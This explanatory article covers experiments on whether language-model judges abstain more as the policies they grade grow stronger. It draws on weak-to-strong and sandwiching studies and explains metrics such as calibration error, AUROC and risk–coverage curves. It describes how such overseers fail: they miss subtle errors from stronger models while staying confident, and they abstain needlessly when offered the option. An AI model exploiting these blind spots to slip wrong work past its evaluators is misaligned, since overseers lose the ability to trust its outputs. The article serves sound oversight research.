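# Experiments that test whether an evaluator abstains more as the model it evaluates grows more capable

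## The question and the parts of the experiment

Researchers and developers use language models to mark the output of other language models, because human marking is slow and expensive. The evaluator decides whether an answer is right, and an evaluator that is a language model is called a judge. The model whose answers are marked is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, though some papers call it the generator. Policies improve quickly, so a judge that can check one policy's answers may be unable to check its successor's. Some evaluators can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict. A good evaluator should abstain more often when it can assess fewer of the answers.

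To test whether a real evaluator abstains more as the model it evaluates grows more capable, an experimenter gives the same evaluator answers from a series of increasingly capable policies and compares how often it abstains with how often it is right. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked abstention, confidence and accuracy together along such a series. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured one or two of these.

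### A small model marking mathematics

An experiment might use a small language model to mark solutions to competition mathematics problems. Five models of increasing ability attempt the same 500 problems. The small model reads every solution without an answer key and replies "right", "wrong" or "cannot tell". The weakest of the five makes obvious mistakes, such as a last line that contradicts the first. The strongest makes few mistakes, and they occur within long, orderly arguments. For example, it may overlook a case near the start and reason correctly from there. The experiment tests whether the small model replies "cannot tell" or "right" when it fails to find such a mistake.

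Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models as both solvers and evaluators, on 2,347 problems from eight mathematics benchmarks. One evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. This percentage is the evaluator's error detection rate. Evaluators could give only two verdicts, correct or incorrect. If one reached its length limit before giving a verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted the reply as half a "correct" verdict and half an "incorrect" one. The study therefore shows a steep drop in error detection, but not whether the evaluators would have abstained if given the option.

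A judge's overall accuracy can mask a loss of this kind. A judge that accepts nearly everything is right whenever the policy is right, so its accuracy rises as the policy improves, even if it catches no errors. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues gave the judges four right and four wrong solutions per problem where there were enough of both.

### Why abstention might serve as a warning

Anyone who runs a judge can count its "cannot tell" replies without an answer key, but they need a key to measure its accuracy. Keys become scarce once policies are more capable than the people who would write them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that produces a million lines of complicated code, where people could not reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If a judge's abstention rate rose from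 10% to 40% between one policy and the next, its operator would have a reason to bring in a stronger evaluator before anyone had labelled any answers.

This works only if the judge abstains more often where its verdicts are less accurate. A judge decides whether to abstain by estimating its own reliability, and that estimate may be wrong on the same answers as its verdicts. Checking this requires measuring abstention and accuracy on the same questions, so the test has to use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Burns and colleagues accept the same compromise. They use correct labels to measure results in today's experiments, although nobody will have such labels for tasks that only superhuman models can solve.

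A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If a judge fails to abstain on mathematics problems with known answers, its abstention rate deserves little trust elsewhere. A pass is encouraging, but the judge may still fail on material unlike the test.

### The four parts

The fixed evaluator uses the same model version, instructions and amount of reasoning for every policy, because otherwise a change in the abstention rate could come from the evaluator. Keeping a hosted model constant takes some care. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They found that 7 of its 350 verdicts on one benchmark changed between two rounds of collection. A stronger evaluator also may not abstain better. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that have no answer, and found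 that greater scale and higher accuracy did not bring better abstention.

The series of policies runs from weak to strong on a stated measure of ability. The capability gap is the distance between policy and evaluator on that measure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express it in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, on which a gap of 400 points means that the weaker side should win about one game in eleven. All the policies should answer the same questions, because changing questions and policies together mixes the effects of problem difficulty and solver strength. Zhou and colleagues found that markers accept fewer correct solutions when problems are hard, and catch fewer wrong ones when the solver is strong.

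The abstention rule determines when the evaluator gives no verdict. One form of the rule gives the evaluator an explicit option to abstain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked judges whether a text met a criterion and let them answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". The other form sets a confidence threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a judge's verdict if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise pass the case to a stronger judge. The experimenter uses the same form throughout the series. The experimenter also records a forced verdict for every answer, which is the verdict the evaluator gives when it may not abstain, because without it nobody could tell whether the evaluator was right to abstain. Coverage is the share of answers on which the evaluator gives a verdict when it may abstain,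 and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts.

Confidence is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that its verdict is right. A person or model can state it as a number, or the experimenter can read it from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible verdicts. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. For example, about 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right. Evaluators are often poorly calibrated. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo compare chatbot answers, it agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs, and its confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly by being too high.

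A poorly calibrated evaluator can still abstain usefully if its less confident verdicts tend to be the wrong ones, because a stricter cut-off can separate them from the rest. But finding that cut-off requires labelled answers, and a cut-off chosen for one policy's answers may not work for the next policy's.

Ground truth is a label of correctness that comes from outside the evaluator and stays hidden from it. Zhou and colleagues used a program to compare each final answer with the key, and a language model to catch answers the program wrongly rejected. Mistaken labels make an evaluator look overconfident when it confidently contradicts them. On one set of factual questions, Li and colleagues had a person re-examine 26 items that JEV and GPT-6 had both apparently got wrong, and on 24 of them the evidence did not support the label.

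### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong setups

Two earlier lines of work supply the basic arrangement, in which a weaker evaluator faces a stronger model and the experimenter has the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which the experimenter picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. For example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model and try to reach answers in which they can justifiably be confident. Experts take part only at the end, to score the result, and an answer key can replace them if the dataset has one. The participants rated their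 confidence in each answer, and some of their most confident answers were wrong. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the same protocol for writing software requirements and let the non-expert reply "DontKnow" to questions beyond their understanding.

The weak-to-strong setup replaces the human non-expert with a small model. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced it as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman systems, which nobody can yet observe. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. On language tasks, the larger model typically performed much better than its supervisor. The setup works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so experimenters can repeat it across many capability gaps. The term also covers setups in which the weaker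 model judges the stronger one without training it, as in the mathematics example.

Burns and colleagues note that their design resembles sandwiching. Both designs measure how much good work a weak supervisor can get from a strong model. An abstention experiment uses the same arrangement for a narrower purpose, to test whether the supervisor becomes less certain as it makes more mistakes. Neither Bowman's participants nor Burns's small models could abstain.

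### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the small mathematics judge grades solutions from the weakest policy, half of them right and half wrong. When it must give a verdict, it is correct on 90% of them, and when it may abstain, it abstains on 10%. The invented figures below show four ways the same judge might behave on solutions from the strongest policy, again half right and half wrong.

| Outcome | Forced verdicts that are correct | Abstention rate |
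|---|---|---|
| Abstention rises in step with error | 65% | 45% |
| Abstention stays flat and confidence stays high | 65% | 10% |
| Abstention rises although accuracy holds | 90% | 45% |
| Abstention falls | 65% | 3% |

Someone relying on the signal sees only the last column.

If abstention also rises, that person sees a 45% abstention rate and rightly concludes that the judge is struggling. The verdicts it still gives may remain dependable, but many more cases must be sent elsewhere. JEV came close to this pattern when Li and colleagues tested it with a rule that abstained on every pair of answers for which its confidence fell below 0.9. On one benchmark, JEV picked the better answer in 92.8% of pairs and the rule abstained on 25%. On a harder one, JEV picked the better answer in 81.3% of pairs and the rule abstained on 65%, including 90% of the pairs JEV had got wrong. Because the benchmarks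 contained different questions, these results show that a judge's confidence can fall as difficulty in general rises, but they are only indirect evidence about stronger policies.

A flat rate falsely reassures the operator, who reads 10% both times and carries on while a third of the forced verdicts are now wrong. The same rule had a similar result on another part of the harder benchmark, where JEV's accuracy was only 70.9% and the share passed on was 63%, no higher than before. The rule did worse on 200 general responses that had no reference text to check against. JEV was right on 53.5% of them, little better than a coin toss, with an average confidence of 0.91. Models that answer questions themselves can also be overconfident. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose an option in 60% of the legal multiple-choice items that had no correct option, and its stated confidence in those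 choices also averaged 0.91.

A second judge may not expose the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors JEV made with the most confidence. Three other language models repeated those errors in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

Abstention can also rise while the judge's accuracy holds, perhaps because the stronger policy writes longer answers or uses unfamiliar notation that the judge can still follow. The extra abstentions waste reviewers' time, and an operator who has investigated several false alarms will be slower to act on a real one. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, produced unwarranted doubt of this kind with imaginary three-sided dice. A language model read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Given the fullest descriptions, its predictions were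 almost exactly right, but its stated confidence averaged 14.8 out of 100.

The fourth outcome is the most dangerous, since the signal improves while the judge gets worse. Lail's dice experiment shows that a model can be more confident when its predictions are worse. With no information about a die, the model's error averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its confidence averaged 90.9. With the fullest descriptions, its error averaged 0.007. Going by average confidence, a cut-off of 50 would have had it abstain on these near-perfect predictions and commit to the ones it made with no information. This reversal did not occur when the model had only a vague hint: its error averaged 0.54 but its confidence averaged 0.4, so the same cut-off would rightly have held those predictions back. Lail varied the information given to the model and involved no policy, so the result does not show that stronger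 policies have this effect. There is still some reason to fear it in mathematics, because Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that visible slips become rarer as solvers improve. If visible slips are what prompt a judge to reply "cannot tell", a stronger policy will prompt that reply less often. The abstention rate may also fall for a harmless reason, which is that better policies write solutions that are easier to check. The operator cannot distinguish these explanations from the abstention rate, but an experimenter with the answer key can.

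## Measuring abstention, confidence and accuracy

For every answer, the experimenter records whether the answer is right, the judge's forced verdict (accept or reject), the judge's confidence in that verdict, and whether the judge abstained when it had the option. The experimenter computes all the measures below from these records, separately for each policy, and tracks them along the series. Several measures are necessary because a judge can get worse while still scoring well on any one of them.

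### Accuracy on right and wrong answers

Two rates describe the forced verdicts:

- Acceptance rate on right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
- Error detection rate = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls these rates sensitivity and specificity, and estimates them on answers that people have also labelled. A judge with a low acceptance rate rejects good work, and one with a low error detection rate misses mistakes. Both rates are needed to assess a judge, because one that accepts everything has a perfect acceptance rate and one that rejects everything has perfect error detection.

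Raw accuracy is the share of all forced verdicts that are correct. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are right, then

raw accuracy = p × acceptance rate + (1 − p) × error detection rate.

Raw accuracy therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. Suppose a policy improves from 40% of answers right to 90%. Meanwhile the judge's acceptance rate rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and its error detection rate falls from 0.70 to 0.20. These figures are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real judges, whose acceptance of right answers approached 100% as solvers improved. For 1,000 answers from each policy, the counts are:

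| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 400 | 900 |
| Right answers accepted | 340 | 855 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 420 | 20 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.76 | 0.875 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.575 |

Raw accuracy goes up by more than 11 points, although the judge now accepts 80 of every 100 wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score higher on the stronger policy, at 0.90.

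Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate and the error detection rate, so the two rates count equally whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. Here it falls to 0.575, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest raw accuracy.

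Collot and colleagues also show that a weak judge understates differences between models. The measured difference in pass rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which equals the acceptance rate plus the error detection rate minus one. In the worked example, J falls from 0.55 to 0.15. At the later rates, a true difference of 10 points between two policies would appear as 1.5 points.

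Balanced accuracy does not show which of its two rates changed. A judge that rejects nearly everything could also score 0.575, so any report should include both rates. The score also does not show how likely a particular rejection is to be correct. In the example, 420 of the judge's 480 rejections of the weaker policy's answers are correct (87.5%), but only 20 of its 65 rejections of the stronger policy's answers are (31%). Nearly all of this drop occurs because the stronger policy gives fewer wrong answers. Even with its original rates, the judge would have been correct in only 34% of its rejections. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) calculates the same effect for models that look for invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations were fake, about 16% of the flags raised by the best of its independent checkers would be correct.

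### Abstention rates and the mix of answers

Coverage (verdicts given ÷ all answers) is one minus the abstention rate. Like raw accuracy, the abstention rate is a weighted average:

abstention rate = p × abstention rate on right answers + (1 − p) × abstention rate on wrong answers.

Take a judge that always abstains on 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. When the policy improves from 40% right to 90% right, the total falls from 22% to 12%:

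- Weaker policy: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%
- Stronger policy: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

The judge has not changed, yet its abstention rate has almost halved. Even if it abstained on all of the stronger policy's wrong answers and still on 10% of the right ones, the total would be 19%, below the original 22%. The drop alone therefore does not show that the new policy is easier for the judge to assess, though an operator might conclude that it does.

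An experiment therefore has to report abstention separately for right and wrong answers. Using equal numbers of each removes the effect of the mix (this judge would abstain on 20% both times), but a judge that abstains on 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would also total 20%. Operators without an answer key cannot separate the two rates, so they can infer little from a fall in abstention alone after a policy upgrade.

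Even the separate rates don't show whether a judge abstains when it should. A judge should abstain when its own verdict would be wrong, either because it would reject a right answer or because it would accept a wrong one. If it spots an error and confidently rejects the answer, it has no reason to abstain, even though the answer is wrong. To find the cases where it should abstain, the experimenter needs a verdict on every answer.

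### Forced verdicts on the abstained answers

Selective risk is the number of incorrect verdicts divided by the number of verdicts given. When it rises, errors are getting past the abstention rule. Reports of selective risk should also include coverage, the share of cases that receive a verdict, because a judge that abstains on 99 cases out of 100 and is right about the other one has a selective risk of zero.

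A judge's abstention rate and its accuracy on the answers it judges do not determine how accurate it would be if it could not abstain. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 60% of answers and 90% of those verdicts are correct. Its accuracy over all the answers could be anywhere from 54%, if it would have been wrong every time it abstained, to 94%, if it would have been right every time. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data and try to estimate the score a classifier would have had if it could not abstain. They prove that this is impossible when the classifier always abstains on certain inputs, because it could perform arbitrarily badly on them, so their methods need some randomness in the abstentions. An experimenter who controls the judge can more simply ask it for a verdict even when it abstains.

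Forced verdicts can reveal differences between judges with the same abstention rate. Suppose two judges each abstain on 200 of 1,000 answers, a rate of 20%. When forced to give verdicts on the answers they abstained on, one judge is wrong on 120 and the other on 20. The second judge withheld 180 correct verdicts to avoid 20 errors. It is useful to compare a judge's error rate on the abstained answers with its selective risk. If they are equal, the judge might as well have abstained at random.

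When the evaluator can abstain, the result also depends heavily on how the experimenter counts abstentions. Kim and colleagues tested bibtex-updater, a rule-based citation checker that could leave an entry undecided. It caught 82% of fake citations when they counted undecided entries as valid, and 99.2% when they excluded those entries, which reduced coverage to 86%. They report coverage alongside every figure that excludes abstentions, and also score the results as if the checker had flagged every entry it left undecided.

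An experiment should count crashes and time-outs separately from abstentions, because a judge that runs out of time has not chosen to abstain. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests AI-written programs for checking the work of AI agents, counts missing and invalid decisions in the denominator and gives them no credit. That rule stops a program from improving its score by failing to answer. In an abstention experiment, applying it to abstentions would make justified ones look like errors.

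### The risk–coverage curve

Each confidence threshold produces one value of coverage and one of selective risk, and plotting these pairs gives the risk–coverage curve. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if the judge's confidence is informative, also reduces selective risk. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower area is better.

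A judge that can abstain only by replying "cannot tell" gives one point on a plot of risk against coverage instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) handles a similar mismatch between models that have learned to abstain and models that use a threshold. It adjusts the threshold until both have the same coverage, then compares their risk. An experimenter can likewise match coverage across a series of policies and compare, for example, the judge's selective risk at 80% coverage on each.

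The curve has a best possible shape, which gives a standard for how much abstention should rise. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes an ideal classifier that accepts all its correct predictions before any incorrect ones. If its accuracy without abstention is a, it can answer a share a of the cases without error. At higher coverage, its selective accuracy is at most a ÷ coverage.

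In the worked example with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judge's forced accuracy falls from 0.775 on the weaker policy to 0.575 on the stronger one. Even if the judge were less confident in every wrong verdict than in any right one, it would have to abstain on 22.5% of the weaker policy's answers and 42.5% of the stronger policy's to avoid every error. If it abstained on 10% of each, its selective risk could be no lower than 14% on the weaker policy and 36% on the stronger one. A real judge's confidence separates right from wrong verdicts less well, so it must abstain more to reach the same selective risk.

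The AURC rises both when the judge makes more errors and when it ranks its errors higher in confidence relative to its correct verdicts, and the AURC alone does not distinguish the two. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also criticise it for giving too much weight to the most confident errors. For example, in a set of ten verdicts with one error, moving the error from first to second place in order of confidence lowers the AURC by 0.10, while moving it from fifth to sixth lowers it by only 0.02.

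Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of errors in the given verdicts by the total number of answers instead of the number of verdicts given. Each of those moves then lowers the area by 0.01. In their tests on six data sets, switching to the AUGRC changed the ranking of confidence methods on five. The equal weighting suits an abstention experiment because an error above the threshold goes unreviewed whether the judge's confidence was 0.95 or 0.99.

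### When confidence stays high and accuracy falls

The simplest test of calibration is to subtract forced accuracy from mean confidence. A positive difference means the judge is overconfident on average. In the next example, the judge has the same acceptance and error detection rates as before, is always 80% confident, and receives equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each policy.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
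|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.575 |
| Judge's mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Mean confidence of a calibrated judge | 0.775 | 0.575 |

The judge starts almost perfectly calibrated on average. By the end, its confidence is more than 22 points too high, and there has been no sign of this error in its output.

A calibrated judge would lower its confidence mainly in the answers it accepted. With only its own verdict to go on, it would report 74% confidence when it accepted one of the weaker policy's answers and 54% when it accepted one of the stronger policy's. Its confidence in rejections would fall only from 82% to 80%. Under a rule that requires at least 70% confidence, it would give every verdict on the weaker policy but abstain on every answer from the stronger policy that it was inclined to accept, which is 87.5% of that policy's answers. The judge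 with unvarying confidence would abstain on none.

Averages can also conceal errors that cancel out. If a judge is 20 points overconfident on half its verdicts and 20 points underconfident on the rest, the gap is zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against this. The experimenter sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and calculates

ECE = the sum over all bins of (verdicts in the bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

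Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that calibration error is never smaller than the gap between the mean score and accuracy, because an average of absolute differences cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average difference. Calibration error can be much larger than the gap, as a case from their proofs shows. A judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being right, but 75% of them are right. It gives the other half a probability of 0.75, but only 25% of them are right. The mean score and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, but every probability is off by 0.5, so the calibration error is 0.5.

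In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) of 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. When the judges stated their confidence, Qwen3-235B-A22B chose correctly in 77% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.12, while GPT-4o chose correctly in 50% and had an ECE of 0.39. This comparison varies the judge and keeps the answers fixed, so it shows only that less accurate judges are not necessarily less confident.

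ECE does not show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident, and its value depends on the choice of bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can also push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. That constant confidence cannot distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for an incorrect one). It does not reward a model for ignoring differences between cases in this way, but it combines calibration with the ability to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, so a poor score does not identify the cause.

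### Calibration also depends on the mix

The stationary judge in the last example looked badly overconfident because half of the answers were wrong. On the policies' natural output, it accepts the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as in that balanced test, but its accuracy rises from 0.76 for the weaker policy to 0.875 for the stronger one (see the first table). A calibrated judge's average confidence would rise with its accuracy. Confidence fixed at 0.80 would be 4 points too high for the weaker policy and 7.5 points too low for the stronger one.

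For this reason, Afrin and Shihab treat calibration as a property of a judge on a particular distribution of cases. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers in general. In medical imaging, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error generally grew as class proportions moved away from those in the development data.

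A balanced test can therefore make a judge look overconfident simply because the judge expected most answers to be right, as they are in ordinary use. An experimenter can separate this from a real loss of ability by calculating confidence and accuracy at both the balanced mix of right and wrong answers and the policy's natural mix. One balanced set is enough for both calculations, because the experimenter can reweight it to the natural mix, provided that its right answers and its wrong answers are each typical of the policy. A loss of error detection remains visible under either weighting if the report gives the error detection rate separately.

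### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely an evaluator's confidence matches how often its verdicts are correct. The usual measure of ranking, or whether correct verdicts receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct verdict has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance.

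A judge can be well calibrated without its confidence separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and the reverse is also possible. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold would make it abstain on everything or nothing. A judge that reported 99% confidence in its correct verdicts and 98% in its incorrect ones would have an AUROC of 1, but it would never abstain under a threshold of 0.9, however many mistakes it made. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in several language models, whose confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones well but had a high ECE.

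The distinction shows up in judges. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo compare summaries, they read its confidence from the probability of its verdict and also asked it to state its confidence as a number. The verdicts agreed with the human majority 76% of the time in both cases, and the ECE was almost the same, at 0.196 for the probabilities and 0.194 for the stated numbers. But the AUROC was 0.731 for the probabilities and 0.548 for the stated numbers, so abstaining based on the stated numbers would have been little better than abstaining at random.

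Recalibration usually doesn't change how confidences are ranked. If the experimenter replaces every confidence of 0.9 with 0.7 and every 0.8 with 0.6, the order stays the same, and so do the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classifiers with temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It improved the ECE but left the distance from the ideal risk–coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks changed the order and brought the largest improvements. The curve moved further from the ideal as they made the images less like the training data. Stronger policies may present a judge with a comparable change, but Rabanser and Papernot did not test that.

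Rescaling can still change how often a judge abstains. When Afrin and Shihab adjusted the scores of eight judges with a correction fitted on other kinds of task, coverage at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 74% to 37%. Calibration affects how many verdicts pass a fixed threshold, and ranking affects which ones pass. An abstention signal needs both, because the number of abstentions should follow the judge's error rate and the abstentions should fall on its errors.

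Even a model with a respectable AUROC may have to discard many correct answers when it abstains to reduce errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly and had an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%. Most of the AUROCs they collected from studies of factual question answering lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Models that assess their own work may do much worse. Across 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models, *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that mean confidence differed by only 0.005 between correct and incorrect decisions. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and data set, the models were more confident when they were wrong.

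The AUROC does not reflect how many verdicts are wrong. It can stay at 0.75 while forced accuracy falls from 0.775 to 0.575, if the judge orders its verdicts equally well on both policies. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has a better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has a better risk–coverage curve throughout. The judge's accuracy changes along a series of policies, so an experimenter also needs the risk–coverage curve.

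The mix of right and wrong answers also affects this AUROC. Suppose the judge from the worked examples is 90% confident whenever it accepts and 60% confident whenever it rejects. If half of the stronger policy's answers are right, the judge's AUROC is 0.44, worse than chance, because most of the judge's errors are confident acceptances. If 90% are right, which is the policy's natural rate, the AUROC is 0.67, because most acceptances are now correct. A comparison between policies therefore has to hold the mix constant for AUROC as well as for accuracy, abstention and calibration.

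## Fixing the abstention rule and testing whether it carries over

Keeping the judge the same for every policy takes more than using the same model. Before the judge sees any test answers, the experimenter should fix:

- the model version, including the numerical precision of its weights
- the full prompt, including the wording and order of the permitted replies
- the sampling settings and the number of replies per answer
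- any tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code
- the token budget, which limits how much the judge can write before its verdict
- the method of measuring confidence and the treatment of unreadable replies
- the confidence threshold
- the calibration set, which is the set of labelled answers that determines the threshold

A confidence threshold can fail when only the prompt changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for small language models answering multiple-choice science questions, aiming for errors on at most 10% of the questions answered. When they kept Qwen3-4B's threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%. A threshold chosen for the new prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36%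 of the questions instead of 67%. A prompt with formal academic phrasing did almost no harm. Nobody can be sure in advance which edits are harmless, so the prompt's wording should stay exactly the same.

Weight precision and the token budget for reasoning also affect abstention. Gemma-3-4B answered 29% of the questions with 16-bit weights but only 6% with 4-bit weights, although its accuracy fell by less than four points and Salem and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version. *AbstentionBench* found that a larger token budget for reasoning generally made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, though it improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

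Unreadable replies can be mistaken for abstentions. Afrin and Shihab asked judges for a single number between 0 and 1. One judge failed to give a readable number in 21% of its replies, and failure rates ranged from 2% to 11% across prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. Afrin and Shihab recorded these replies as 0.5. A rule that requires confidence above 0.5 would treat every such failure as a decision to abstain.

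### Ways to obtain an abstention

The most direct method is to let the judge reply "cannot tell", but models may choose that option simply because it is there. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, all of which had an answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4-nano was the worst affected, choosing "Unknown" for 69% of the questions in one of the two data sets. Ling and colleagues then re-asked the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

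When Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option makes models abstain on questions they can answer. The 66% figure supports this for only some of the questions, since a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The models got about 79% of all the questions right without the extra option, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average. A judge with a 66% chance of being right might reasonably abstain if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

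For an abstention experiment, the more serious problem is that the effect of offering the option to abstain may vary across the series of policies. Ling and colleagues found that models chose "Unknown" more often when a question took more steps to solve. They did not test judges, but a "right or wrong" verdict resembles a true-or-false question, so a judge may also abstain more often on a stronger policy's longer solutions, even if it can still follow them. An experimenter can check for this by collecting the forced verdicts in a separate run, with a prompt that does not offer the option.

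*AbstentionBench* found that larger models do not abstain better when it tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 20 data sets containing questions that nobody could answer as posed, for example because they lacked a necessary fact. Models with extra training in reasoning declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than versions without it. Ling and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models in the Gemma 4 family chose "Unknown" less often on answerable questions. Together, these results suggest that scale may reduce needless abstention without increasing necessary abstention. Both studies tested models that answer questions rather than judge answers, and the models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and 2025. An unanswerable question also differs from a solution that is too hard for a judge to check, because the solution does have a correct verdict.

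The alternative to an explicit option to abstain is a confidence threshold. The experimenter can store one verdict and one confidence value for each answer, then try different thresholds later without running the judge again.

Besides stated numbers and verdict probabilities, experimenters can use agreement across repeated judgements as a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues developed a version called simulated annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and average the probabilities. They compared the three measures on judges that had to choose the better of two chatbot answers:

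| Judge | Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated number | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stated number | 0.306 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Probability of the verdict | 0.293 | 0.581 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.058 | 0.632 |
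| Mistral-7B | Stated number | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Probability of the verdict | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 |

Mistral-7B's stated confidence numbers and probabilities ranked its verdicts slightly worse than chance. Weak-to-strong experiments may have the same problem, because their judge is weak by design. Simulated annotators made Mistral-7B's confidence modestly informative. Jung and colleagues also had the model write 20 explanations per case and measured how much the explanations differed in meaning, but this was less effective, with an AUROC of 0.572.

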